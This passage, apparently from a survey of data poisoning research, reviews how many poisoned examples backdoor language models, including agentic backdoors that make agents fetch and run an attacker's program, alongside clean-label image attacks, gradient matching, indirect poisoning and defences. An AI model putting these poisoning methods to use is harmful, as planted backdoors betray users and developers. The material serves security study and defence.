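Souly and colleagues then moved to fine-tuning, where they could vary the amount of clean data more easily. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. For every poisoned example, they included one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

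The team fitted a formula to these results, where n is the size of the dataset, β is the number of poisoned examples and ASR is the attack success rate:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The attacker needs only about four more examples when the dataset grows a hundredfold, so the required number is nearly constant. The researchers warn that small changes to the data could produce a different equation, so the formula summarizes their experiments but is a poor basis for predictions about much larger datasets.

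The language-switching backdoor gave a similar result on GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, mattered much more than dataset size. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples required from 20 to 90. The developer normally chooses the learning rate, so an attacker can't know the required number in advance.

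Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, repeated the comparison with a more complicated behaviour. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to take a hidden action through software tools when a trigger appeared. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181 over 161 runs, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common only from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and it showed no steady trend as the poisoning rate rose.

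Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training error was almost the same. A number of poisoned examples that works in one experiment may fail in a repeat, so an attacker with only one attempt would want to use more than the apparent minimum.

In *PoisonForge* (2026), researchers fine-tuned 12 models with only 10 poisoned examples, or 1% of the training set. They wanted to make a model mention a chosen name on one kind of task. The attack worked 38.8% of the time on average, and its success rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models in at least one version of the experiment.

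The number of poisoned examples needed stays about the same as a dataset grows, but it varies by a factor of roughly a hundred between behaviours and training methods. The figure of 250 documents comes from one behaviour, gibberish output, at one stage of training, so it is not a general threshold for poisoning a language model.

### Why extra clean text might not help

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects roughly cancel. A larger model is trained on more clean data, which dilutes the poison, but it also learns more from each example, so it might need only a few documents to learn a pattern that a small model would need many to learn. This is a hypothesis, since they did not measure how much each effect contributed.

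The hypothesis fits *Data Poisoning in LLMs: Jailbreak-Tuning and Scaling Laws* (Bowen and colleagues, 2024), which, as Souly and colleagues summarise it, concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Zhang and colleagues note that Bowen's team fine-tuned finished models instead of training new ones, so the result may not apply to pretraining. In the Zhang team's own experiments, larger models were more vulnerable to context extraction, but size explained little of the vulnerability to the other three attacks. *PoisonForge* found no consistent relationship between vulnerability and size among models of 2 to 32 billion parameters.

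The greater learning efficiency of larger models also can't be the whole explanation. Souly and colleagues trained models of the same size, 600 million parameters, on half, one and two times the normal amount of data. The largest dataset had four times as much clean text as the smallest, but the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

A simpler explanation is that most clean text has nothing to do with the backdoor. If the trigger is a phrase that almost nobody uses, nearly every document containing it is poisoned. Another billion pages about football or tax law provide no evidence about what should follow the phrase, though they can still weaken the backdoor because each update changes parameters it relies on.

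If this is right, the absolute number of poisoned documents should matter less when honest text covers the same topic as the poison. In the belief attack by Zhang and colleagues, for example, a poisoned model claimed that California is larger than Texas. Many web pages give the correct areas, and a larger dataset would probably contain more of them. To counter them, an attacker might well need more poisoned documents as the dataset grew. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack only at 0.1%, and Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, so neither study measured this.

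The proportion of clean data also affects how well a backdoor stays hidden. In the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models with at least as much clean data as poison misbehaved on no more than 2% of inputs without the trigger. When poison outnumbered clean data, only 7 of 27 did. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the behaviour, while the clean examples taught it to misbehave only when the trigger was present. An outsider's poison will never outnumber the clean data in pretraining, so this ratio matters mainly in fine-tuning.

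Some researchers still express the amount of poison as a rate. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) sets it as a share of tokens and fits curves to the results. The curves changed with model size and training progress, so even here a single rate doesn't describe how vulnerable a model is.

### A harder behaviour, and a failed 250

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours would need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested this in October 2026 on AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent.

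With 250 documents, the backdoor had a 0% success rate at all three sizes after every later stage of training. The researchers ran each configuration only once, but all five failed, so 250 documents of this kind are unlikely to be enough.

The documents in this study were much shorter than those used for the gibberish backdoor, which makes the two results harder to compare. Here, 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or about 200 tokens each. The 250 documents therefore held around 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the study by Souly and colleagues. The run with 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, on the largest model is a closer match. In that run, the agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of the test prompts. This backdoor is weak, but it may be enough for an attacker who can reach thousands of users.

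Raising the rate to 0.1%, or around 500,000 documents, made the attack much more successful. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the success rates, again counting any success in 32 attempts, were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% from the smallest model to the largest. All three had trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison, so the difference comes from size. This is some of the clearest evidence for Bowen and colleagues' view. However, the three sizes cover a small range, and repeated runs differed widely, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle model.

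The researchers also tried 50,000 documents at each size, this time with larger datasets for larger models and a rare string of characters as the trigger. If the number of documents alone determined success, the three results should have been similar.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoning rate | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
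| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The figures differed between models but didn't follow the poisoning rate, since the middle model did best. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could account for much of the difference. For this behaviour, it remains unclear whether the rate or the absolute number of poisoned examples matters more.

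The wording of the documents mattered at least as much as their number. At the same 0.1% rate, on the same largest model and with the file path as the trigger, one style of document succeeded 92.7% of the time and another 3.2%. A failure with 250 documents shows only that those documents were insufficient, and a cleverer attacker might need fewer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) does not assume that success rates carry over from one experiment to another, and the spread of these results supports that caution.

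### Clean training afterwards

A deployed chatbot has had a lot of training since its last poisoned example. Souly and colleagues measured some of the effects of such training by continuing Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few cases to say why. The models also responded less often to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which would make a surviving backdoor harder to find by accident.

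Fine-tuning had a stronger effect. The team put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with clean, harmless examples. After 100,000 of these, the attack's success rate was close to zero, however much poison they had used.

The researchers also simulated safety training. They treated German as the forbidden behaviour and trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero. This test favours the defender, because the examples directly correct the behaviour that the attacker planted. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't write examples against it, except by luck or because safety training covers the behaviour anyway.

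That distinction may explain Zhang and colleagues' mixed results. Their jailbreak backdoor disappeared during safety training, which largely teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Their gibberish backdoor survived the same training, perhaps because none of the data covered what to do after the trigger. This can't be the only factor, because Llama's backdoor faded after training on purely harmless examples.

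*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites Souly and colleagues as having shown that backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but they did not claim this. They say they have not assessed survival through realistic safety training, and their backdoors mostly faded in a simulated version. The agent study itself provides better evidence of survival, though with 0.1% of the data poisoned. Its strongest backdoor succeeded 30.2% of the time straight after pretraining and 92.0% after clean supervised fine-tuning, because the model had to learn the format of an agent's conversations before it could act on the trigger. The success rate stayed above 90% through DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for solving them.

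None of the published studies covered here shows a few hundred pretraining documents producing a harmful behaviour that lasts into a finished chatbot or agent. The gibberish experiments used few documents but stopped before safety training. The agent experiments included the later training, but a strong effect required far more documents.

### Larger models, and an attacker whose documents always get in

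The largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Developers now train models on trillions of tokens. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up 0.000004% of the data, about a fortieth of the lowest rate at which the team's attack succeeded. Nothing in the trend across the team's models suggests that the attack would stop working, but Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues as models grow.

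In all of these experiments, the researchers also added the poisoned documents directly to the finished dataset, so every document was included. An outsider has no guarantee of this and would have to target more than 250 pages to place 250 documents.

Anthropic argues that the findings help attackers less than they might seem to, because the hard part was always getting material into the dataset. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make that page longer. It is uncertain whether one very long page would work as well as 250 separate ones. The results on batch density suggest that it would be less effective if its text ended up in only a few batches. But Anthropic is right that getting 250 documents into someone else's training set is much harder than writing them.

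## Whether the attacker can choose the labels

In the language-model experiments, the attackers wrote every word of their poisoned documents, so they controlled both the model's inputs and the outputs it learned to produce. An attacker who targets an image classifier often controls only the images. They might, for example, publish a photograph of a heron that someone else then labels.

### Labels, inputs or both

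Carnerero-Cano and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can change only the labels, only the inputs, or both.

| Control | What the attacker does to the heron photograph | Who might have this control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | Leaves the photograph alone and records it as "pigeon" | An annotator |
| Inputs only | Alters the photograph, which someone else then labels | The owner of the website |
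| Both | Adds a white square and records it as "pigeon" | An employee who can edit the dataset |

In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels. The main problem is choosing which ones to flip, because there are too many combinations to try them all. Qiu describes a shortcut by Paudice and colleagues, in which the attacker finds the single flip that most increases the model's error on a separate set of examples, keeps it, and looks for the next one. Although the attacks work, Qiu writes that control over labels may be too strong an assumption.

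An attacker who can change only labels can still plant a backdoor, even though the trigger never appears in a training photograph. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) demonstrated this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes, such as birds, frogs and trucks. Changing 2% of the labels, or 1,000, planted a backdoor that worked on 99.4% of images with the trigger and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.8 percentage points. The researchers chose labels that would push the model's parameters in much the same direction as photographs with the trigger would have. Searching the photographs for strange patches would therefore not catch a dishonest annotator.

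### Why a wrong label teaches so much

Most backdoor attackers change both the input and the label, as in the white-square example. The model learns what a heron looks like from many clean photographs, so only the white square explains why a poisoned photograph of a heron is labeled "pigeon". Training also adjusts a model most strongly on the examples it gets wrong, so each poisoned photograph has a large influence until the model connects the square with "pigeon".

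Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) found in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that about 75 photographs of this kind, or 0.15% of CIFAR-10, were enough for a very effective backdoor.

The model learns from the poison because the label doesn't fit the bird, and a human checker would notice it for the same reason. Turner and colleagues showed that the checker could find poison without looking through all 50,000 training photographs. They poisoned 100 of them, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean photographs, and used it to rank the whole training set by how badly each label fitted. The 300 worst-fitting photographs included about 20 poisoned ones, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. The checker would miss the other 80, but 20 herons with identical white squares and the label "pigeon" would reveal the attack.

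The attacker could try to avoid this by putting the square only on real pigeons. Turner and colleagues tested this, and it mostly failed. Even when they added the trigger to 1,250 photographs, a quarter of the target class, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The model could recognise these photographs from their contents, so training did little to make it rely on the trigger.

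### Correct labels on photographs that are hard to recognise

Turner and colleagues got around this with what they called label-consistent attacks, which make correctly labelled photographs harder to recognise before adding the trigger. A person can still see that the photograph shows a pigeon, but it is harder for the model to classify, so the white square becomes the easiest feature for predicting the label.

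The researchers tried two ways of doing this. One used a generative model, which can produce images partway between two others, to move each photograph a fifth of the way towards a different class. The other made small changes to the pixels, chosen to make a separately trained classifier misclassify the photograph. They limited these changes enough that every altered photograph they inspected still matched its label. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, the largest permitted change would move each colour value by about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

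The pixel changes worked better. With only 75 poisoned photographs, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. Turner and colleagues also checked that the model was relying on the trigger. When they removed it from the poisoned training photographs, the model misclassified them, even though it was accurate on ordinary photographs.

These 75 photographs had a clearly visible trigger in one corner, and the researchers had switched off data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping and cropping training photographs. With augmentation on, the corner trigger became almost useless. The researchers then put a much fainter version in all four corners, so some would survive any crop. This attack generally needed at least 300 photographs, or 0.6% of the dataset. The attacker could still use a fully visible trigger on the finished model, which raised the success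 rate to nearly 100% whenever the faint one had succeeded more than 20% of the time.

An attacker who must use correct labels therefore needs perhaps only a few hundred extra photographs. The knowledge required is a bigger obstacle. Turner and colleagues generally assumed that the attacker knew the model's design and how the victim would train it, and had similar data. When they gave the attacker less information, the attacks became weaker but still beat the simple version with unaltered pigeon photographs.

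### One photograph, no trigger

An attacker can't always put a trigger in the model's input. A guard at a security desk, for instance, might stop someone from wearing strange glasses in front of the camera. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack that makes a model misclassify one particular photograph that the attacker never alters.

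The attack exploits the way a neural network represents images. Its earlier layers turn a photograph into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer uses them to choose a class. Two photographs that look different to a person can have nearly the same features. If an attacker wants the model to classify a certain fish as a dog, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker picks the photograph of the fish, called the target t, and an ordinary photograph of a dog, called the base b.
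2. They search for a new image x that looks like the dog but has almost the same features as the fish.
3. They publish x, and a person who sees a dog labels it "dog".
4. During training, the model learns to put x on the dog side of the boundary between the classes. The fish has almost the same features, so it ends up on the dog side too.

For step 2, the attacker looks for the x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

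where f(x) is the list of features for x. The first term is small when the model's features for the new image match those for the fish. The second is small when the image's pixels match those of the dog. The number β sets the balance between them. If β were zero, the attacker could simply use the photograph of the fish, which a person would label "fish". If β were enormous, the result would be the original dog, which would do nothing.

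Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a pretrained network. They froze every layer but the last, so the features could not change, and retrained the last layer to tell dogs from fish. One poisoned photograph among 1,801 was enough to make the network misclassify a chosen target image. They repeated the experiment with 1,099 different targets and it worked every time, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

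This test was favourable to the attacker. The last layer had more adjustable parameters (2,048) than there were training photographs, so it could fit any label to any photograph. The researchers say a 100% success rate isn't generally possible. The attacker also knew the model and its parameters, though not the training data. Knowing the model is plausible if the victim starts from a well-known public one, as many do.

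When training could change every layer of a smaller network, a single poisoned photograph no longer worked. Training changed the network's features so that the poisoned image resembled its own class again, while the target's position among those features stayed the same. To prevent this, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each poisoned photograph. With 50 of these made from different base photographs, the attack made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The success rate rose to 70% for aeroplanes that were already hard for the network to recognise.

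### Poisoning a network that starts from nothing

Even in the harder test, Shafahi and colleagues began with a trained network. If the victim trains a new network from random parameters, the attacker has no existing features to aim for. *MetaPoison* (2020) was the first clean-label attack to work in this setting. It simulated parts of the victim's training and adjusted the poison according to the result. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues calculate that this took as much computing as 8,893 passes through the training data, while their own method, gradient matching, needed roughly as much as one pass.

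A gradient gives the direction in which a training step should move the model's parameters to reduce its error on an example. The gradient of an otter photograph labelled "dog" would push the model towards calling that otter a dog, but a human checker would catch the wrong label. In gradient matching, the attacker instead makes tiny changes to correctly labelled dog photographs until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. The victim trains on what look like ordinary dog photographs, and each step also makes the model a little more likely to call the otter a dog.

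If g_t is the gradient of the mislabelled otter and g_p is the combined gradient of the poisoned dogs, the attacker minimises

1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

The result is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Geiping and colleagues first considered matching the size of the gradients too, but it varies too much during training, so the formula uses only their direction. The attacker computes the gradients on one clean model they trained themselves and hopes the alignment will hold for the victim's model as it changes.

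Geiping and colleagues made a standard network trained on ImageNet misclassify one photograph of an otter by altering 0.1% of the training photographs, or more than a thousand. They changed each pixel value by less than 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The attacker knew the design of the victim's network but not its random starting point, the order of the data or the random flips and crops, and didn't need to know the rest of the training set. The researchers describe this as the first poisoning attack to make a network trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset misclassify a chosen image.

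### The same attacks under ordinary conditions

These success rates are hard to compare because each team chose its own network, training method and limit on visible changes. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt four attacks under conditions close to the originals, then changed the conditions one at a time.

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) describes the convex polytope attack, which is aimed at models the attacker doesn't know. It uses several poisoned images whose features surround the target's and average out to them, so no single image has to match the target's features exactly. In a hidden-trigger backdoor, the poisoned photographs have the same features as images with the trigger but don't visibly contain it.

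| Attack | Poisoned photographs | Success rate close to the original conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision (*Poison Frogs*) | 50 | 92% |
| Convex polytope | 5 | 88% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 500 | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 | 69% |

The attacks weakened considerably under more realistic conditions. When the victim used ordinary data augmentation, the success rate of feature collision fell to 51% and that of convex polytope to 19%. On a more widely used network, the hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell to 18%. Anyone training an image classifier in 2020 would probably have made these changes to improve accuracy, not as a defence.

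Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that some of the "clean" photographs were visibly damaged, including one of a cat that feature collision had made unrecognisable. The second term of the *Poison Frogs* formula discourages visible changes but doesn't forbid them, and De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, say that it can't guarantee a clean-label image. Later researchers generally set a hard limit on how much each pixel's value can change. All the attacks became less effective when Schwarzschild and colleagues applied the same limit to each, 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

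They also concluded from their tests that the percentage of poisoned data wasn't a fair way to compare attacks, because an attack's success could depend strongly on the size of the dataset even when the percentage stayed the same. Souly and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about language models five years later.

The attacker's knowledge of the model makes an even larger difference. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) tested attacks from the same benchmark against victims who were adapting an existing model. Feature collision succeeded 99% of the time when the attacker knew the model, but only 10% when they didn't. The label-consistent backdoor succeeded 1% of the time in either case, but Turner and colleagues had designed it for models trained from scratch.

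Hong and colleagues also proposed a defence that takes little computation. Before training, the victim adds a little random noise to every photograph and removes it again with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns noise into clear pictures. This process removes most of the attacker's pixel changes. With a small amount of noise, the success rate of feature collision fell from 99% to zero, while the model's accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 93.3%. The defence was weaker for models trained from scratch, where the attacks still succeeded 2–16% of the time.

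The need to look innocent therefore handicaps an attacker, who has to hide the poison in tiny details. A defender can disturb these details without knowing which photographs are poisoned, but this would not correct a photograph of a heron labelled "pigeon".

### Clean labels in text classification

Small changes to pixels have no exact equivalent in text, because changing even one word is visible. An attacker who wants a classifier to rate any film review containing a certain phrase as positive could add the phrase to reviews that are already positive. This has the same problem as the square on real pigeons, because the model can recognise a positive review without the phrase.

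Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, applied the same principle as Turner and colleagues, but picked examples that were already hard to recognise instead of making them harder. For film reviews, these might be positive reviews that consist mostly of complaints. The attacker trains a stand-in model on the dataset, uses it to score every example that has the desired label, and adds the trigger to those for which the model gives that label the lowest probability. They also tried picking examples just above or just below the point where the model was undecided, but the lowest-probability ones generally worked best.

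They tested this on two sets of film reviews and one of hate speech, with four kinds of trigger: an added sentence, an added word, an unusual sentence structure and a Biblical style of writing. Choosing examples this way made the attacks significantly more successful than adding the trigger to random examples, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. In many cases, the attacks also beat BITE, one of the strongest earlier clean-label attacks on text. The attacker didn't need to know which model the victim would train, because examples that were hard for the stand-in model were usually hard for the others too.

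However, the attacker had to read the whole training set and then edit particular examples in it. An outsider could read a public dataset but could rarely alter the reviews they wanted to. They could write ambiguous reviews of their own, but if the dataset had human annotators, the annotators would decide whether each review was positive. This attack fits an insider who can edit text but not labels, or someone who redistributes an altered copy of a public dataset.

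### What correct labels can and can't prevent

Correct labels can still mislead a model, because the model also learns from its training data which examples are common, and an attacker can distort how often examples appear without adding any false labels.

Suppose a classifier separates herons from other birds by height alone, and the true dividing line is 76 cm. In its clean training data, the tallest other bird is 60 cm and the shortest heron is 90 cm, so the classifier puts its line halfway between them, at 75 cm. It correctly identifies a heron of 80 cm. An attacker then adds one bird of 74 cm with the correct label, "other". The halfway point moves to 82 cm, and the classifier now misclassifies the 80 cm heron.

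*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) mathematically analyses an attacker who may add correctly labelled examples to make the learner fail on a particular input. The attackable rate is the probability that a randomly drawn input is one on which some such attack would succeed. A learner can have a very low ordinary error rate but a high attackable rate. The paper shows that this can happen even to support vector machines, a standard method that places its dividing line as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class.

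Linear rules divide the classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. A learner can guarantee a low attackable rate for these rules only if there is a gap between the classes. If honest examples can lie arbitrarily close to the line, no amount of data is enough. Even with a gap, the amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Image classifiers use thousands of dimensions, so this isn't much reassurance.

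Defenders are better off if the attacker can add only a limited number of examples. For a broad family of rules, Blum and colleagues showed that the amount of honest data needed grows almost in proportion to that number. A defender can get this protection by splitting the data into separate parts, training a model on each and letting the models vote. Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can corrupt at most one vote. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, collecting more honest data reduces the share of inputs at risk. This differs from the language-model backdoors, perhaps because honest examples near the dividing line directly counter the attack, whereas honest text rarely contains the trigger.

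Goel, Hanneke and colleagues later allowed the learner to abstain. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrected some of their arguments and extended the approach. Examples arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts a label or abstains before receiving the correct one. The attacker can insert any number of correctly labelled examples, but the learner is not penalized for abstaining on those.

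In the height example, such a learner would call birds of up to 60 cm "other", birds of 90 cm or more "heron", and abstain on anything in between. The attacker's 74 cm bird would narrow the gap to between 74 and 90 cm. The learner would still abstain on the 80 cm heron, but it would never mislabel a bird. Correct labels can only narrow the gap, so the attacker helps the learner. The learner also doesn't abstain very often. The thousandth honest bird can fall in the gap only if it is closer to the true line than any earlier honest bird on its side, and the chance of that is at most 2 in 1,000. Over the first 1,000 honest birds, the learner would abstain on an average of at most about 14.

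This fails if honest labels are sometimes wrong. A single 65 cm duck labelled "heron" would lead the learner to call every taller bird a heron. Heinzler's main extension deals with labels that are wrong at random. The learner can't trust any one label, so it has to decide when it has enough evidence to update the gap. She proved limits on both wrong answers and abstentions, but only for rules with a single threshold, such as a height cutoff. This is far from a guarantee for a neural network trained on photographs. As far as she knows, nobody had analysed this problem before.

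### Two assumptions inside "clean-label"

The term "clean-label" assumes both that the attacker can't set the label and that a person will look at the example. Either assumption can hold without the other, but they often hold together because the person who looks at a photograph is also the one who labels it. Geiping and colleagues, for example, imagine a luggage scanner whose training images all pass a human check.

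| How the data gets its labels | Can the attacker set the label? | Does a person look at the example? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff label photographs from the web | No | Yes |
| Outside antivirus software labels files for a malware detector | No | Usually not |
| An annotator labels photographs, with occasional checks by a supervisor | Yes, if the annotator is the attacker | Sometimes |
| Software copies captions from web pages | Yes, by writing the caption before collection | Rarely |

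Shafahi and colleagues give the example of malware, where the attacker needs the antivirus software to give the file a certain label but doesn't need the file to look harmless to a person. Schwarzschild and colleagues similarly note that avoiding automated detection may often matter more than fooling the human eye.

An attacker can put a photo of a heron with a white square on the web and caption it "pigeon", and probably nobody will look at it before training. The attacker therefore doesn't need to hide changes in the pixels. Carlini and Terzis needed only three wrongly captioned pairs to change a model's answer for one image, whereas gradient matching took more than a thousand altered photographs on ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the models and datasets were different, but it shows that poisoning could be much easier when no human checks the labels.

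A label the attacker can't change offers little protection if they can replace the whole input. For example, someone who gains control of an image that a dataset captions "heron" can replace it with a picture of a pigeon, making the caption wrong.

Hong and colleagues explain that researchers put so much work into clean-label attacks because datasets with carefully assigned labels are often small, which can make tampering hard to hide. The budgets and success rates in clean-label experiments therefore apply mainly to curated datasets. They probably overstate what an attacker would need to poison an unchecked collection from the web.

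### In language-model pretraining, the next word is the label

In pretraining, the label is the next token of the text. When the model trains on the sentence "The heron is a wading bird" from a birdwatcher's blog, it at one point receives "The heron is a wading" as input and learns to predict "bird". Each word is the label for the words before it and part of the input for the words after it.

In language model pretraining, each word is the label for the text before it, so a blogger who writes a page controls both its inputs and its labels. An outsider who can get one page into the pretraining data has the same control over that page as an employee who can edit both the photographs and the labels has over an image dataset. Someone who can only add a comment to another person's page controls less of the input but still chooses every label in the comment.

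This is why the language-model attackers could write their poison so directly. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted was effectively a dirty-label attack. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* uses two approaches, declaration-based poisoning, which describes the behaviour the attacker wants, and demonstration-based poisoning, which gives examples of it. Neither requires anyone else's cooperation over labels.

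Fine-tuning data has more varied labels. In an example conversation, the label is the written answer, so whoever writes the answer controls the label. In preference data, the label is an annotator's choice between two replies, and the person who wrote the replies may have no say in that choice.

However, a direct attack on text puts both the trigger and the unwanted response in the data, where a developer can find them. A developer who suspects a certain phrase can search for it, and one who finds a page of random tokens after a strange phrase can delete it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making language models learn a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared anywhere in the training data. They call this indirect poisoning. It resembles gradient matching, in which the model learns to misclassify a picture of an otter that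 isn't in its training set.

The researchers used gradients to work out which text to add, then trained language models from scratch on data in which less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned. The models performed no worse on standard tests. To protect a dataset, its owner could add this text to it and later give a suspect model the secret prompt. If the model produced the secret response, it had almost certainly trained on the dataset, as the probability of this happening by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. Older methods depend on a model having memorised parts of its training data, which developers try to prevent.

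An attacker could use the same technique to plant a response that no search of the training data would find. This would take more technical skill than writing the trigger and response on a web page, because the attacker must compute gradients on a model. It might also take more text. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.005% would be 5 million tokens, about 12 times as many as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Because nobody reads most pretraining data, an outsider has little reason to go to this trouble, but would have more if developers got better at finding direct poison.

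## Insiders, contractors and annotators

Someone who works on a dataset can change it in ways that a stranger on the web can't. Carlini and colleagues criticize poisoning researchers for presuming that an attacker can modify the training set and not asking how. This criticism fits the published threat models better than the broader one that early research assumed insider access. Some researchers say that the attacker is an insider. Others give the attacker powers that only an insider would have, or describe an outsider but don't explain how the outsider gets data into the training set.

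### The outsourced trainer

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) presented the first backdoor poisoning attack and is also the clearest case of stated insider access. In its scenario, a user who can't afford to train a neural network pays another company to do it. The user sends a description of the network's layers, receives the trained parameters, and accepts the network if it is accurate enough on private test data. The trainer works for a different company but counts as an insider because they have authorised access to the training process.

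This attacker can do almost anything as long as the model keeps the user's network design and reaches the required accuracy. They can add training examples with any labels, change the training algorithm's settings, or write the parameters by hand.

Gu and colleagues controlled both the data and the training settings when they planted a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of the image. In some runs, training on the poisoned data didn't converge until they changed the size of the updates or the number of images in each batch. An attacker who could only supply images couldn't have made those changes. The finished networks gave the attacker's intended output on more than 99% of digits with the trigger, and their error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a clean network's.

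They then poisoned a detector for American traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector mistook more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker for speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it.

In the last experiment, a victim downloads the American detector and retrains its final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The new detector correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. The researchers then strengthened the backdoor by editing the model directly, without any further poisoned data. They found the neurons that responded to the trigger and multiplied the weights feeding into them by 20. Accuracy on signs with the trigger fell to 45.1%, while accuracy on ordinary signs fell to 68.3%.

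Such broad access was unusual in 2017. Gu and colleagues note that earlier researchers typically let the attacker influence a fixed share of the data, or send inputs to a system that kept learning, but not change the training algorithm. One of the earlier attacks they describe targeted Autograph, which learned to recognise malicious network traffic and updated itself as it ran. The attackers fed it misleading traffic until it learned to flag harmless traffic too. Outsiders could therefore carry out some of the earliest poisoning attacks, and researchers began to consider attackers with full control of training about a decade later.

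### Insider powers without a named insider

Other researchers don't say who the attacker is, but assume powers that only an insider would have. Sosnin and colleagues analyse an attacker who knows all the training data, the order in which the model receives it and the value of every parameter at every step. This attacker can even change their goal partway through training in response to how the model is developing, which an outsider couldn't do because they can't watch the training run.

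Sosnin and colleagues assume this because they are proving a worst case. Wang and colleagues leave "poisoning access" unexplained, which is a bigger gap because their new attack matters only if someone can get that access.

Some researchers have an outsider in mind but add the poison themselves. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) point to Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection of language tasks that anyone is encouraged to contribute to, and to OpenAI's use of prompts from its customers. An outsider could plausibly submit poisoned examples by these routes, but the researchers didn't try to, and instead inserted the examples directly into their own copy of the data. Carlini and Terzis similarly assumed that their attacker could change both an image and its caption.

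Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues explicitly exclude insiders. They assume that everyone who maintains, copies or downloads the dataset is honest and does not help the attacker.

### What an insider can do that an outsider can't

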